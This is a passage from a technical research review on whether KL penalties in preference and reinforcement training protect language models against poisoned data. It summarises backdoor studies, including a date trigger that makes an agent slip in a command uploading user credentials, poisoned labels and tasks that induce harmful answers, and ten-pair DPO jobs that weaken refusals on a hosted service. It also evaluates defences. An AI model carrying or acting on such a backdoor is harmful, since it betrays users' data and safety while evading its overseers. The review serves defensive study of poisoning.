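| Pallakonda and colleagues | SFT demonstrations and the attacker's own reward | 0 and 0.08 | Poisoned SFT model | 99.7% to 99.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Training tasks | No KL term in the stated objective | None | 64% to 76% after training on mathematics |

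### Poison in shared completions

Blagoev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems with GRPO. Four participants each answered the same prompts and then trained on everyone's answers. One malicious participant shared correct solutions that began with an irrelevant phrase. The reward checked only the final answer, so these solutions received the maximum score. Without a penalty, the honest participants' models produced the phrase in nearly all their answers within about 40 updates.

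An appendix reports the same attack with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1. It concludes that the penalty gave "minimal defense" and made ordinary learning worse. The success rates appear only as curves, and no larger coefficient was tested.

The attack works because the training code treats the malicious solutions as if the policy had written them. Suppose 3 of the 12 solutions to a problem are malicious and correct, and the other 9 are wrong. After GRPO rescales the rewards, each malicious solution gets an advantage of about 1.7, and training raises the probability of every token in it, including the phrase. If the code subtracted the penalty directly from that advantage, a coefficient of 0.1 would cancel it only at a log-ratio of 17 nats. The code actually puts the penalty in the loss, so this calculation only roughly indicates why 0.1 was too small. The optimal-policy formula doesn't explain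 the result. A correct solution earns the same reward with or without the phrase, so the best policy for the penalised reward would use the phrase no more readily than the reference does.

The closest parallel in preference training is an attacker who writes the responses, as in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments. There, too, the model is trained on the attacker's behaviour without having to produce it first. An annotator who can only label the model's own responses lacks this advantage, and a KL coefficient of 0.1 might restrain such an annotator more.

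### Poison in demonstrations

Pallakonda and colleagues most directly compared training with and without a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 3,181 clean conversations and 3,181 poisoned copies, in which the trigger, a system date in 2026, led the agent to add a hidden command that uploaded the user's credentials. They then applied GRPO for 1,000 to 1,250 steps with a reward that favoured the hidden command after the trigger and penalised it elsewhere. False positives in the table are hidden commands without the trigger. The sampling temperature controls how random the output is.

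| Model | Training | Attack success rate, greedy decoding | False positives, temperature 1.5 | False positives, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | SFT only | 99.6% | 2.04% | 2.96% |
| 4B | SFT, then GRPO at 0.08 | 99.7% | 1.60% | 2.48% |
| 4B | SFT, then GRPO at 0 | 99.7% | 0.98% | 2.06% |
| 8B | SFT only | 99.7% | 2.54% | 4.12% |
| 8B | SFT, then GRPO at 0.08 | 99.9% | 2.20% | 4.08% |
| 8B | SFT, then GRPO at 0 | 99.8% | 1.94% | 3.78% |

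The attack success rates show almost nothing about the penalty's effect. They were already near their maximum before GRPO began, and the reference was the poisoned SFT model, so the penalty did not discourage the backdoor.

The false positives are more informative. In each comparison, the run with a penalty falls between the SFT model and the run without a penalty, which is what we would expect if the penalty kept the policy closer to its reference. The differences are small, and the repeated seeds varied the sampling, not the training.

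GRPO also seems to have stopped far from its optimum. On an untriggered prompt, the reward was 0.30 points higher if the model did not produce the hidden command. At a KL coefficient of 0.08, the optimal-policy formula therefore predicts that the odds of a false positive should fall by a factor of about 40 (ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards). At temperature 1, the 4B model's false-positive rate fell only from 0.82% to 0.60%, and even with no penalty it fell only to 0.30%. This is likely because the policy rarely produced the hidden command on ordinary prompts, so few samples received the lower reward.

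A penalty's effect on installing a backdoor would be easier to see near the point where the attack begins to work, but measuring it there would take many runs. In a separate series of 161 SFT runs on the 4B model, Pallakonda and colleagues never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss but had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. One run with a penalty and one without could easily differ by that much by chance.

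For preference training, the experiment mainly supports the earlier conclusion that a penalty towards a poisoned reference doesn't help the defender.

### Poison in tasks

Guo and colleagues poisoned only the training tasks and did not change the program that checks answers. Each poisoned task combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that the model lost the reward if it refused. They added 200 such tasks, about 2% of the data, and trained with GRPO for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with eight responses per prompt and clipping at 0.8 and 1.2. Their objective has no KL term, and they list no KL coefficient.

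After training on mathematics, attack success with the trigger rose from 12% to 74% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 14% to 67% for the 7B model and from 9% to 76% for Llama3-8B. After training on clean tasks alone, attack success was between 11% and 16% for these models. An attack counts as a success if any of eight responses to a prompt is harmful, so the share of all responses that are harmful is lower. For Qwen2.5-3B's 74% result, that share could be as low as 9%.

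The missing penalty may not have mattered much. Unlike the inserted phrase in *Hail to the Thief*, the harmful answers here received more reward than refusals, by up to 1 point, so the optimal-policy formula applies at least roughly. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, about 1.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses would be harmful at the start of training. Keeping harmful answers in the minority at the optimum would then require a KL coefficient of about 0.24. The non-zero coefficients of 0.01 to 0.1 in the poisoned GRPO experiments described so far would have been too small.

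Exploration was again important. Success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9% when Guo and colleagues stopped selecting tasks that had already drawn harmful answers from other models. PPO with a poisoned reward model depends on exploration in the same way. The reward is less comparable, because a checker gives the full point every time, whereas an attacker who poisons preferences must first get a reward model to learn the difference in reward.

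That extra step makes their comparison of training methods hard to interpret. They found SFT the easiest method to backdoor, with about 50 examples achieving what took 200 in GRPO. RLHF was the hardest, tested with a PPO attack modelled on Rando and Tramèr's. The KL penalty might explain some of this difference, since PPO normally includes one and their GRPO runs had none. But the PPO attack also used a different trigger and different data, and it depended on a reward model that may have learned the poison poorly.

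## Would a tighter penalty work as a defence?

A looser KL penalty lets a poisoned reward move the policy further from the reference model, so a developer worried about poisoned comparisons might raise the KL coefficient. That would weaken every comparison's effect on the policy, including the clean ones. How well this works as a defence depends on how much useful training the developer loses before the backdoor disappears.

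### What a larger coefficient guarantees

Under PPO, a comparison affects the policy only through the reward, and the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$. If changing one comparison can move any response's reward by at most $\Delta$, it can move the log-odds between two responses by at most $2\Delta/\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves that limit.

*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal privacy guarantee. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record in its dataset multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Engineers usually add noise to get this property, but in KL-regularised training the randomness comes from sampling a response. Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is differentially private with $\varepsilon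 = 2\Delta/\beta$ for any reference model.

For RLHF they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, with a weight vector no longer than $B$. With $n$ comparisons,

$$\varepsilon = \big(2 + 2e^{2B}\big)\,\frac{c\,d}{n\,\beta}$$

where $c$ grows as the comparisons' coverage of the worst-covered direction in feature space gets thinner. I.e., more data and a larger beta both reduce the influence of a single label. If the reward has no extra term for uncertainty, the same figure covers replacing a whole comparison.

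The extension to $k$ poisoned records is short. Change the comparisons one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of a harmful answer by at most $e^\varepsilon$. After $k$ changes,

$$P_{\text{poisoned}}(\text{harmful}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P_{\text{clean}}(\text{harmful})$$

Suppose clean training leaves a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer to a triggered prompt. If the developer wants to keep that chance below 10%, $k\varepsilon$ can be at most 4.6. The table uses the 42,537 "harmless" comparisons, with $B$ and $c$ both set to 1.

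| Features | KL coefficient | $\varepsilon$ per comparison | Poisoned comparisons tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.004 | 1,167 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 116 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 11 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 16 | 0 |

With the 4,096 features of a 7B model and a beta of 0.1, the guarantee doesn't cover even one poisoned comparison. Covering the 212 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned at a 0.5% rate would take a beta of about 75. At that value, the largest reward gap the assumptions allow would raise a response's probability from 50% to only 50.7%, so the policy would learn almost nothing. More data wouldn't help against a fixed poisoning rate, because $k\varepsilon$ depends on $k/n$, which stays the same. Two steps in the published proof also each seem to drop a factor of 2, so the guarantee may cover fewer poisoned comparisons than these figures imply.

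The guarantee holds for each prompt separately, so unlike average KL, it isn't diluted when the trigger is rare. But it requires the comparisons to cover every direction in feature space, and clean data contains no examples of the trigger. If the features represent the trigger separately from ordinary text, coverage in that direction is zero without the poison, so $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the bound gives no protection on prompts that contain the trigger.

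A moderate beta may still protect well in practice, but a vacuous upper bound is not evidence that it does.

### What training loses

Gao and colleagues also measured how true reward, as scored by their large reward model, changes as a policy moves away from its reference. It rises at first, then falls as over-optimisation sets in. Their curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

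with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same form fits DPO-type methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the large model's scores. It roughly halves the error of a quadratic fit.

The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Measured relative to that peak, its shape doesn't depend on the constants:

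| KL, as a share of KL at the peak | True reward gained, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 400% | 61% |

A developer at the peak can therefore halve the divergence and lose only about 5% of the gain. A developer past the peak would do better with a tighter constraint even if no data were poisoned.

If the reward model's scores are normally distributed under the reference model, with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy's KL is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Tripling beta therefore cuts KL to a ninth and leaves about 70% of the peak gain. In the earlier worked example, where the poisoned reward gap was 1, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3 cut harmful answers from 96% to 2.7%. Losing 30% of the peak gain might be acceptable for a reduction that large.

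This is probably the best case for a tighter penalty, and it depends on the reward gap staying small. If the attacker achieves a gap of 3, the same protection requires a beta of 0.9, which leaves about 36% of the gain. The developer also doesn't know the gap in advance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

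$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget in nats. Beyond about $\log M$ nats, extra divergence has no data to support it. (The full formula also reduces $M$ to allow for comparisons that don't carry over to other prompts.) They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The predicted dependence on $M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, although growth in plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest models. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference and didn't train a policy.

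This rule gives a developer a reason to tighten the penalty when data is scarce, but it still allows more movement from the reference model than a backdoor requires. For 42,537 comparisons, $\log M$ is 10.7 nats, while the backdoor in the worked example required 6.4 nats on a triggered prompt.

A much smaller limit on divergence would work if the developer could enforce it on every prompt. If the reference answers a prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, any policy within 0.37 nats of it on that prompt answers harmfully at most 10% of the time, however large the poisoned reward. By the square-root rule, such a limit would preserve only about a fifth of the gain that 42,537 comparisons could support. An ordinary KL penalty doesn't enforce the limit, because a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

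### Reward errors that defeat any coefficient

For some reward errors, no KL coefficient is safe. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy that raises this chance to $1/t$ gains about 2 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of roughly $(\log t)/t$. That is 0.007 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00001 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can keep shifting towards more extreme scores, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any positive beta, and $Z$ in the optimal-policy formula is infinite.

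This is the heavy-tailed case of Kwa and colleagues, who show that such a policy can have a very high reward but no more true quality than the reference. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

That second result doesn't apply to a backdoor, because a poisoned reward model's errors aren't independent of quality. After the trigger, it overrates the worst answers. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds for ordinary reward errors either. They note that bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. However, most bounds would still easily allow a backdoor that needs a reward gap of 1 point.

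A tighter penalty also depends on a clean reference model. If the reference already carries the backdoor, a larger beta can preserve it. Lai and colleagues found that even a dormant backdoor can grow under clean training.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer could target the corrupted labels and leave beta alone. The rDPO loss, which Fu and colleagues included in their comparison, corrects for an assumed share $\rho$ of wrong labels. With $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ as the ordinary DPO loss, where $z$ is beta times the log-ratio gap, it becomes

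$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(z) - \rho\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\rho} \;=\; \ell(z) - \frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,z$$

The extra term pushes the policy further towards the response labelled as preferred. If a share $p$ of labels favours one response, training pushes the policy towards preferring it with probability $(p-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. With $\rho$ at 0.3, 60% agreement is treated as 75%, and agreement of 70% or more is treated as certainty.

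This correction is right for random errors, because they make true preferences look weaker than they are. Poisoned labels on triggered prompts usually agree with each other, so the correction also makes the attacker's preference look more certain.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) compared such losses on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data. They reversed 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest possible effect on the gradient, and with their own earlier attack, which here aimed to move the policy in the direction opposite to clean training. The policies were log-linear and beta was 1.

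The table gives each policy's KL divergence from the policy that clean DPO produces, measured on lists of 100 candidate responses. Lower is better. "Pull" is an extra penalty on the squared distance between the policy's parameters and the reference's. WDPO is a loss designed to handle shifts in the data. Trimming discards the 30% of pairs that could have the largest effect, without guessing which labels are false.

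| Method | No attack | Random | Largest-effect pairs | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with pull | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random errors, but under the targeted attack it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO did. Someone who tested the methods only on random noise would therefore have chosen the wrong defence.

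The pull in the second row is the closest thing here to a tighter penalty. It removed more than half of the damage from the targeted attack, but it also moved an unattacked policy by 0.069 and doubled the error under random noise. WDPO did slightly better than the pull against the targeted attack and worse when there was no attack. Trimming worked very well when the attacker chose the pairs that trimming discards, but it slightly increased the damage from the targeted attack, where it discarded only 42% of the pairs with reversed labels.

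These attacks reversed far more labels than a typical backdoor, and used no triggers. In further tests, Yang and colleagues found that the defences with a pull helped when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of labels, but could do more harm than the attack when the share was smaller. A backdoor that needs 0.5% to 5% of the data is well below the range where they helped.

*TPO* (2026), another robust preference method, has a similar gap in its evidence. Its poisoning tests swap 10% to 40% of the pairs and measure average preference accuracy on clean test data, which wouldn't reveal behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

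Fu and colleagues' comparison did use a trigger, and there rDPO was hardly more robust than plain DPO.

### Filtering and checks on individual prompts

Filtering tries to remove poisoned data before training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI, says that simple anomaly detection failed to stop Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacks on DPO. A poisoned pair may contain two ordinary responses ranked in the wrong order, so looking for odd responses is an unreliable way to find poisoned pairs.

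Imperfect filtering could still help a lot. Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the rate of attacker-chosen mentions rose roughly in proportion to the share of poisoned data. On their fitted curve for Llama-3-8B with Tesla as the target, cutting the poisoned share from 3% to 1.5% of the dataset reduces mentions from 4.4% to 0.5% of responses. Their fits for five other combinations of model and target also predict a more than proportional drop, although two of those fits match the data less closely.

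A developer could also measure KL prompt by prompt after training. Triggered prompts must appear in the training data for the attack to work, so the developer already has examples of them, without knowing which they are. In the worked example, a triggered prompt has a divergence of 6.4 nats even when the average is 0.03. The developer could sort the training prompts by divergence and read the responses to those at the top, which could expose the backdoor without restricting what the model learns elsewhere.

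Measuring divergence from the reference model will probably miss some triggered prompts. Ordinary prompts can also show large divergences, because training is supposed to change the responses to them. The estimates are noisy with few samples, so it would help to examine the first few tokens, which often determine whether the model refuses or complies. If the reference is poisoned, the divergence on triggered prompts may be close to zero.

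Searching for variants of a suspicious string may also help. Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on data in which the stated years 2024 and 2025 were triggers and 2022 and 2023 weren't. The model's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the trigger years. It was also low for 2026 (about 28) and 2027 (about 32), which never appeared in training. A developer who tests strings similar to the trigger may therefore find the backdoor without knowing the exact string. No experiment described so far tests a prompt-by-prompt KL check, so its detection rate is unknown.

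### Has anyone found a coefficient that does both?

No published experiment described here shows a KL coefficient that blocks a preference-data backdoor and keeps the benefits of training. Pathmanathan and colleagues come closest to blocking one, since a larger DPO beta weakened their backdoor, but their two measures concern harmfulness and don't show how the larger values affected helpfulness. Blagoev and colleagues found little protection and worse ordinary learning, but their attacker could insert text directly into training.

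Nobody has ruled out such a coefficient either, and the calculations above suggest that one could exist when the reference is clean, the poisoned reward gap is small and the developer started with a loose penalty. As the gap grows, the same protection quickly comes to require a large loss in the quality of ordinary answers. To settle the question, someone would have to vary beta on a fixed set of poisoned comparisons and report, for each value, the attack success rate on triggered prompts and the true quality of ordinary answers.

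## Are research settings looser or tighter than those used in production?

For PPO, research settings look tighter than production settings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used a KL coefficient of 0.3, at least 15 times the values that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published for their early assistants. For DPO, most attack studies used a beta of 0.1, as did several released models, although learning rates, dataset sizes and numbers of epochs vary in both groups. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish either number for their current systems, and recent open reports often omit them too, so the comparison rests largely on older or smaller models.

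### What developers disclosed up to 2024

OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and Anthropic described an early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Meta published *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Ai2, a nonprofit that releases its training data and code, published *OLMo* (2024).

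| Model | Method | KL coefficient or DPO beta | Reference | Rounds | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO | 0.02 | SFT model | One main round | Shifted so that human-written answers average zero |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | PPO | 0.001 | Initial policy | Repeated, with weekly updates | Raw score |
| Llama 2 | Best-of-*n* selection, then PPO | 0.01 for smaller models, 0.005 for larger ones | Initial policy | Five | Divided by its standard deviation |
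| Llama 3 | DPO | 0.1 | Each round's SFT model (implied) | Six | None |
| *OLMo* | DPO | 0.1 | SFT model (implied) | One, of 3 epochs | None |

All three PPO coefficients are weak, though their units aren't identical. Bai and colleagues reported that KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts only 0.1 points of reward, which is less than the reward difference between two answers when annotators choose one of them 53% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

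The DPO values probably all come from Rafailov and colleagues, who used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Later developers mostly kept the default, and the attack studies seem to have done the same, so their agreement with released models doesn't mean anyone deliberately copied a production recipe.

### Current preference stages

Open models now use several methods at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the length-normalised DPO loss from Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 recipe. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), a report on Polish models, uses DPO-Positive, which adds a term to stop the preferred response from becoming less likely. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) runs DPO on responses the policy has just generated. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) use GRPO with a reward model that reasons in text before scoring. DeepSeek used GRPO for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2*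 (2025), then replaced the final mixed stage with distillation in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

In this table, "not given" means that the developers' account of the stage contains no value.

| Report | Method | KL coefficient or DPO beta | Reference | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | Policy at the start of the stage | 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, 1 epoch |
| *Bielik v3 Small* | DPO-Positive | 0.1 | Not given | 1,800 steps of 64 pairs |
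| *Ministral 3* | Online DPO | Not given | Not given | Rescales beta; labels are probabilities |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, final stage | GRPO | 0.001 | Latest policy, copied every 400 steps | Preference rewards only in the last 400 steps |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | GRPO, all domains together | Varies by domain, no values | Not given | Thousands of steps |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | GRPO with a reward model | Not given | Not given | Helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 |
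| *Nemotron 3 Super* | GRPO with a reward model | Not given | Not given | Separate final RLHF stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO for specialists, then distillation | Not given | Not given | More than ten teachers |

None of the stages in this table comes with a measured KL that one could compare with an attack study.

Olmo 3's beta of 5 looks far larger than 0.1 only because of length normalisation. Dividing by response length gives each nat a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token response, 0.017 in a 300-token response and 0.001 in a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. The setting therefore matches the attack studies for short answers but is nominally much looser for long ones. Ai2 tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs but kept beta fixed, and found that performance rose with more training up to a point and then declined. The length of the run may therefore limit the policy's movement more than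 beta does.

Mistral's recipe limits one weakness of ordinary DPO, which treats one response as the certain winner and so has no finite optimum for the log-ratio gap. Mistral's loss instead weights both responses by a reward model's estimate of the probability that one is better. If the reward model gives the harmful answer an 80% chance of being better, the optimum at beta 0.1 is a gap of ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 nats. That is still more than enough for a backdoor when the reference model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, so the change helps only if beta is fairly large or the poisoned reward model's estimate is close to 50%. Mistral doesn't give its beta, and describes its rescaling only as a way to make the loss less sensitive to beta.

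According to its reports, Nvidia uses GRPO for RLHF, with a reward model it trained on human preferences. The training data included part of a public dataset of votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, so outsiders' votes can influence a GRPO policy in practice. The appendix to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning, because GRPO scores responses with fixed rules and no outside preference labels enter the pipeline. That reasoning holds for GRPO on mathematics but not for Nvidia's RLHF. Nobody has tested how much poisoned data it would take to compromise this kind of reward model.

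Helpfulness scores in *Nemotron 3 Nano* run from 1 to 5, so two responses can differ by at most 4 points. If a poisoned reward model scored harmful answers 4 points above harmless ones after the trigger, and the reference model answered harmfully 0.1% of the time, keeping harmful answers to 10% would require a KL coefficient of at least roughly 0.85, ignoring any rescaling by GRPO. Nvidia also rewards short answers. The shortest in a group gets half a point more than the longest, and another half point if its helpfulness score is at or above the group's 80th percentile. A brief refusal would therefore have a small advantage over a long harmful reply, but it would usually miss the second half point if a poisoned reward model scored it low.

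DeepSeek's two latest reports show that one KL coefficient may not describe a whole model. For V3.2, DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment into one reinforcement-learning stage and found that the best KL penalty strength varied by domain. A weak penalty or none could work best for mathematics. DeepSeek also corrected the K3 estimator so that its gradient is unbiased, which makes the optimal-policy formula a better guide to this recipe than to ordinary GRPO. But the formula can't be used to calculate a harmful-answer rate without the coefficient for general conversation.

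For V4, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. The policy itself acts as the judge, using written criteria and what DeepSeek calls a minimal set of human annotations. An attacker would have fewer labels to corrupt, though each might count for more. DeepSeek then trains one student on the output of more than ten specialists, minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big]$$

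where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. The best student for this loss has the weighted average of the specialists' log-odds. Suppose one of ten equally weighted specialists has a backdoor and answers a triggered prompt harmfully 90% of the time, while the other nine do so 0.1% of the time. The ideal student answers harmfully only 0.25% of the time. But DeepSeek intends the student to learn from whichever specialist suits the task. If the poisoned specialist is the only teacher for that kind of prompt, the ideal student copies its 90%. The KL term in this stage offers no protection, because it measures distance from the teachers and not from a clean earlier checkpoint.

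### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

KL penalties are often weaker when a program can check the answer. Ai2's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) still used substantial coefficients, as the table shows, but Ai2 dropped the KL term at this stage for its later Olmo 3 models. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on Hebrew models, describes a small penalty for its reasoning versions. For Ministral 3, Mistral followed the recipe of its earlier *Magistral* (2025), which removed the KL term. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), outside developers trained adapters on Nvidia's newer model without a KL term.

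| Model | Method | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | PPO | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 13B | PPO, three rounds | 0.1, 0.03, 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 0.1 |
| Bielik v3 | GRPO | 0.001 |
| Dicta-LM 3.0 | GRPO, K3 estimator | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | GRPO | 0.001, with a reference reset every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mathematics | GRPO | Weak or none |
| Olmo 3 | GRPO variant | None |
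| Ministral 3 | GRPO | None |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, trained by outsiders | CISPO, a relative of GRPO | None |

A zero KL coefficient here is weak evidence about the settings used in a preference stage. An answer checker doesn't become unreliable on unfamiliar text as a learned reward model does, and annotators can't affect whether a program passes its tests. Bielik used a DPO beta of 0.1 and a GRPO coefficient of 0.001 for the same model, but these values don't imply a hundredfold difference in constraint. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that coefficients aren't directly comparable even between PPO and GRPO.

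The boundary between the stages is blurring, however. After mathematics and code, Mistral ran a second GRPO stage on general chat and open-ended questions, in which a language model judged each response against a list of criteria. Mistral used the same GRPO recipe for both stages, so it apparently trained on general conversation without a KL penalty. This second stage is closer to an unpenalised preference stage than the mathematics training was, but it isn't one, because its scores came from written criteria instead of human comparisons.

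Later training stages can also change a backdoor introduced through the preference data. Olmo 3 goes through DPO and then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Nothing in the second stage keeps the policy close to the DPO checkpoint, so the backdoor could fade, stay or grow, depending on what the new rewards favour. Ministral's reasoning models use the opposite order, with online DPO last, so no further training would alter a backdoor from the preference stage before release.

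### Closed models and hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the KL coefficient, DPO beta or reference model behind their current systems. InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant provide the best direct evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies have changed their training greatly since. No public evidence shows whether their current preference stages are looser or tighter than those early ones.

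OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives a partial view of how its models respond to DPO. Customers upload their own preference pairs, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, tested whether harmless-looking pairs could weaken refusals in the four models that supported this in April 2026. Ten pairs were enough. On a benchmark of 300 harmful requests, the share of responses that a judge model labelled harmful changed as follows (the "before" figures follow from the reported increases):

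| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6% | 82% |

Yoon and colleagues, who presented the work at ICML 2026, report that each job cost less than two dollars. OpenAI's moderation tool and four of the five language models they used as auditors flagged none of the pairs.

Refusals weakened in general and there was no trigger, so these models don't have a backdoor. The customer also controlled all the training data, whereas a malicious annotator controls a small part of a large dataset. Yoon and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with learning rates 5 or 10 times the service's default, so each preference pair had far more influence than it would in an ordinary preference stage. The study therefore can't show what rate of poisoning would affect OpenAI's own training.

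Yoon and colleagues report a DPO beta of 0.1, but they give it directly after the settings for their open-weight models, and it isn't clear whether they also used it for the hosted jobs. OpenAI's documentation lists beta as an option for customers, so a customer can loosen the penalty as well as choose the data. Yoon and colleagues' result doesn't reveal OpenAI's internal settings, but it does show that a DPO loss with a reference model doesn't by itself preserve a model's refusals.

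In the same study, the attack on Llama-3.1 8B produced harmful responses 85% of the time with low-rank adapters and 63% with full fine-tuning. Many attack studies train adapters, while most large developers update all of the weights. A developer can't assume that a backdoor experiment with adapters understates the risk, even though adapters might hold the policy closer to its reference. However, Yoon and colleagues don't report measured KL, and the two kinds of training may need different learning rates.

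### Comparing the attack studies with these recipes

The table judges how far each attack study's settings would let a policy move, compared with the closest published recipe.

| Study | Setting | Closest published recipe | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, PPO | 0.3, 1 epoch | InstructGPT at 0.02, Llama 2 at 0.005 to 0.01 | Much tighter |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, PPO | 0.1, 1 epoch | The same | Probably tighter |
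| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Not reported | The same | Not comparable |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | 0.1, 2 to 5 epochs | OLMo and Llama 3 at 0.1 | Same beta, probably looser overall |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO | 0.1, 1 epoch | The same | Similar |
| Dutta and colleagues, DPO | 0.1, 1 epoch | The same | Similar |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | 0.2, about 220 steps | The same | Tighter |
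| Fu and colleagues, DPO on Llama-2-7B | Beta not reported | The same | Not comparable |
| Hillel and colleagues, KTO | 0.1 | No close match | Not comparable |
| Lai and colleagues; Hu and colleagues, GRPO | 0.04; 0.02 | GRPO on checkable tasks, from none to 0.1 | Within the range |

A difference in reward scale probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.3 and the older PPO values. The rewards in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* would have to be 15 times as large as InstructGPT's to match its constraint, and 300 times as large as Anthropic's to match that one. The three reward models that Huang and colleagues trained had standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9, so a difference of that size is unlikely. A coefficient of 0.3 is also high for academic work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses 0.05 for most of its PPO runs,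 and in a separate comparison 0.03 gave better results than 0.05 as judged by a held-out reward model.

Differences in learning rate complicate the DPO comparison. Pathmanathan and colleagues used 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, about 28 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for OLMo and Bielik v3. But they trained adapters, which usually need around ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the real difference may be closer to a factor of 3. The DPO runs in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* updated all of the weights at 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the range used for released models, at ten times OLMo's rate and half of Llama 3's.

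### A tight PPO penalty can bias results both ways

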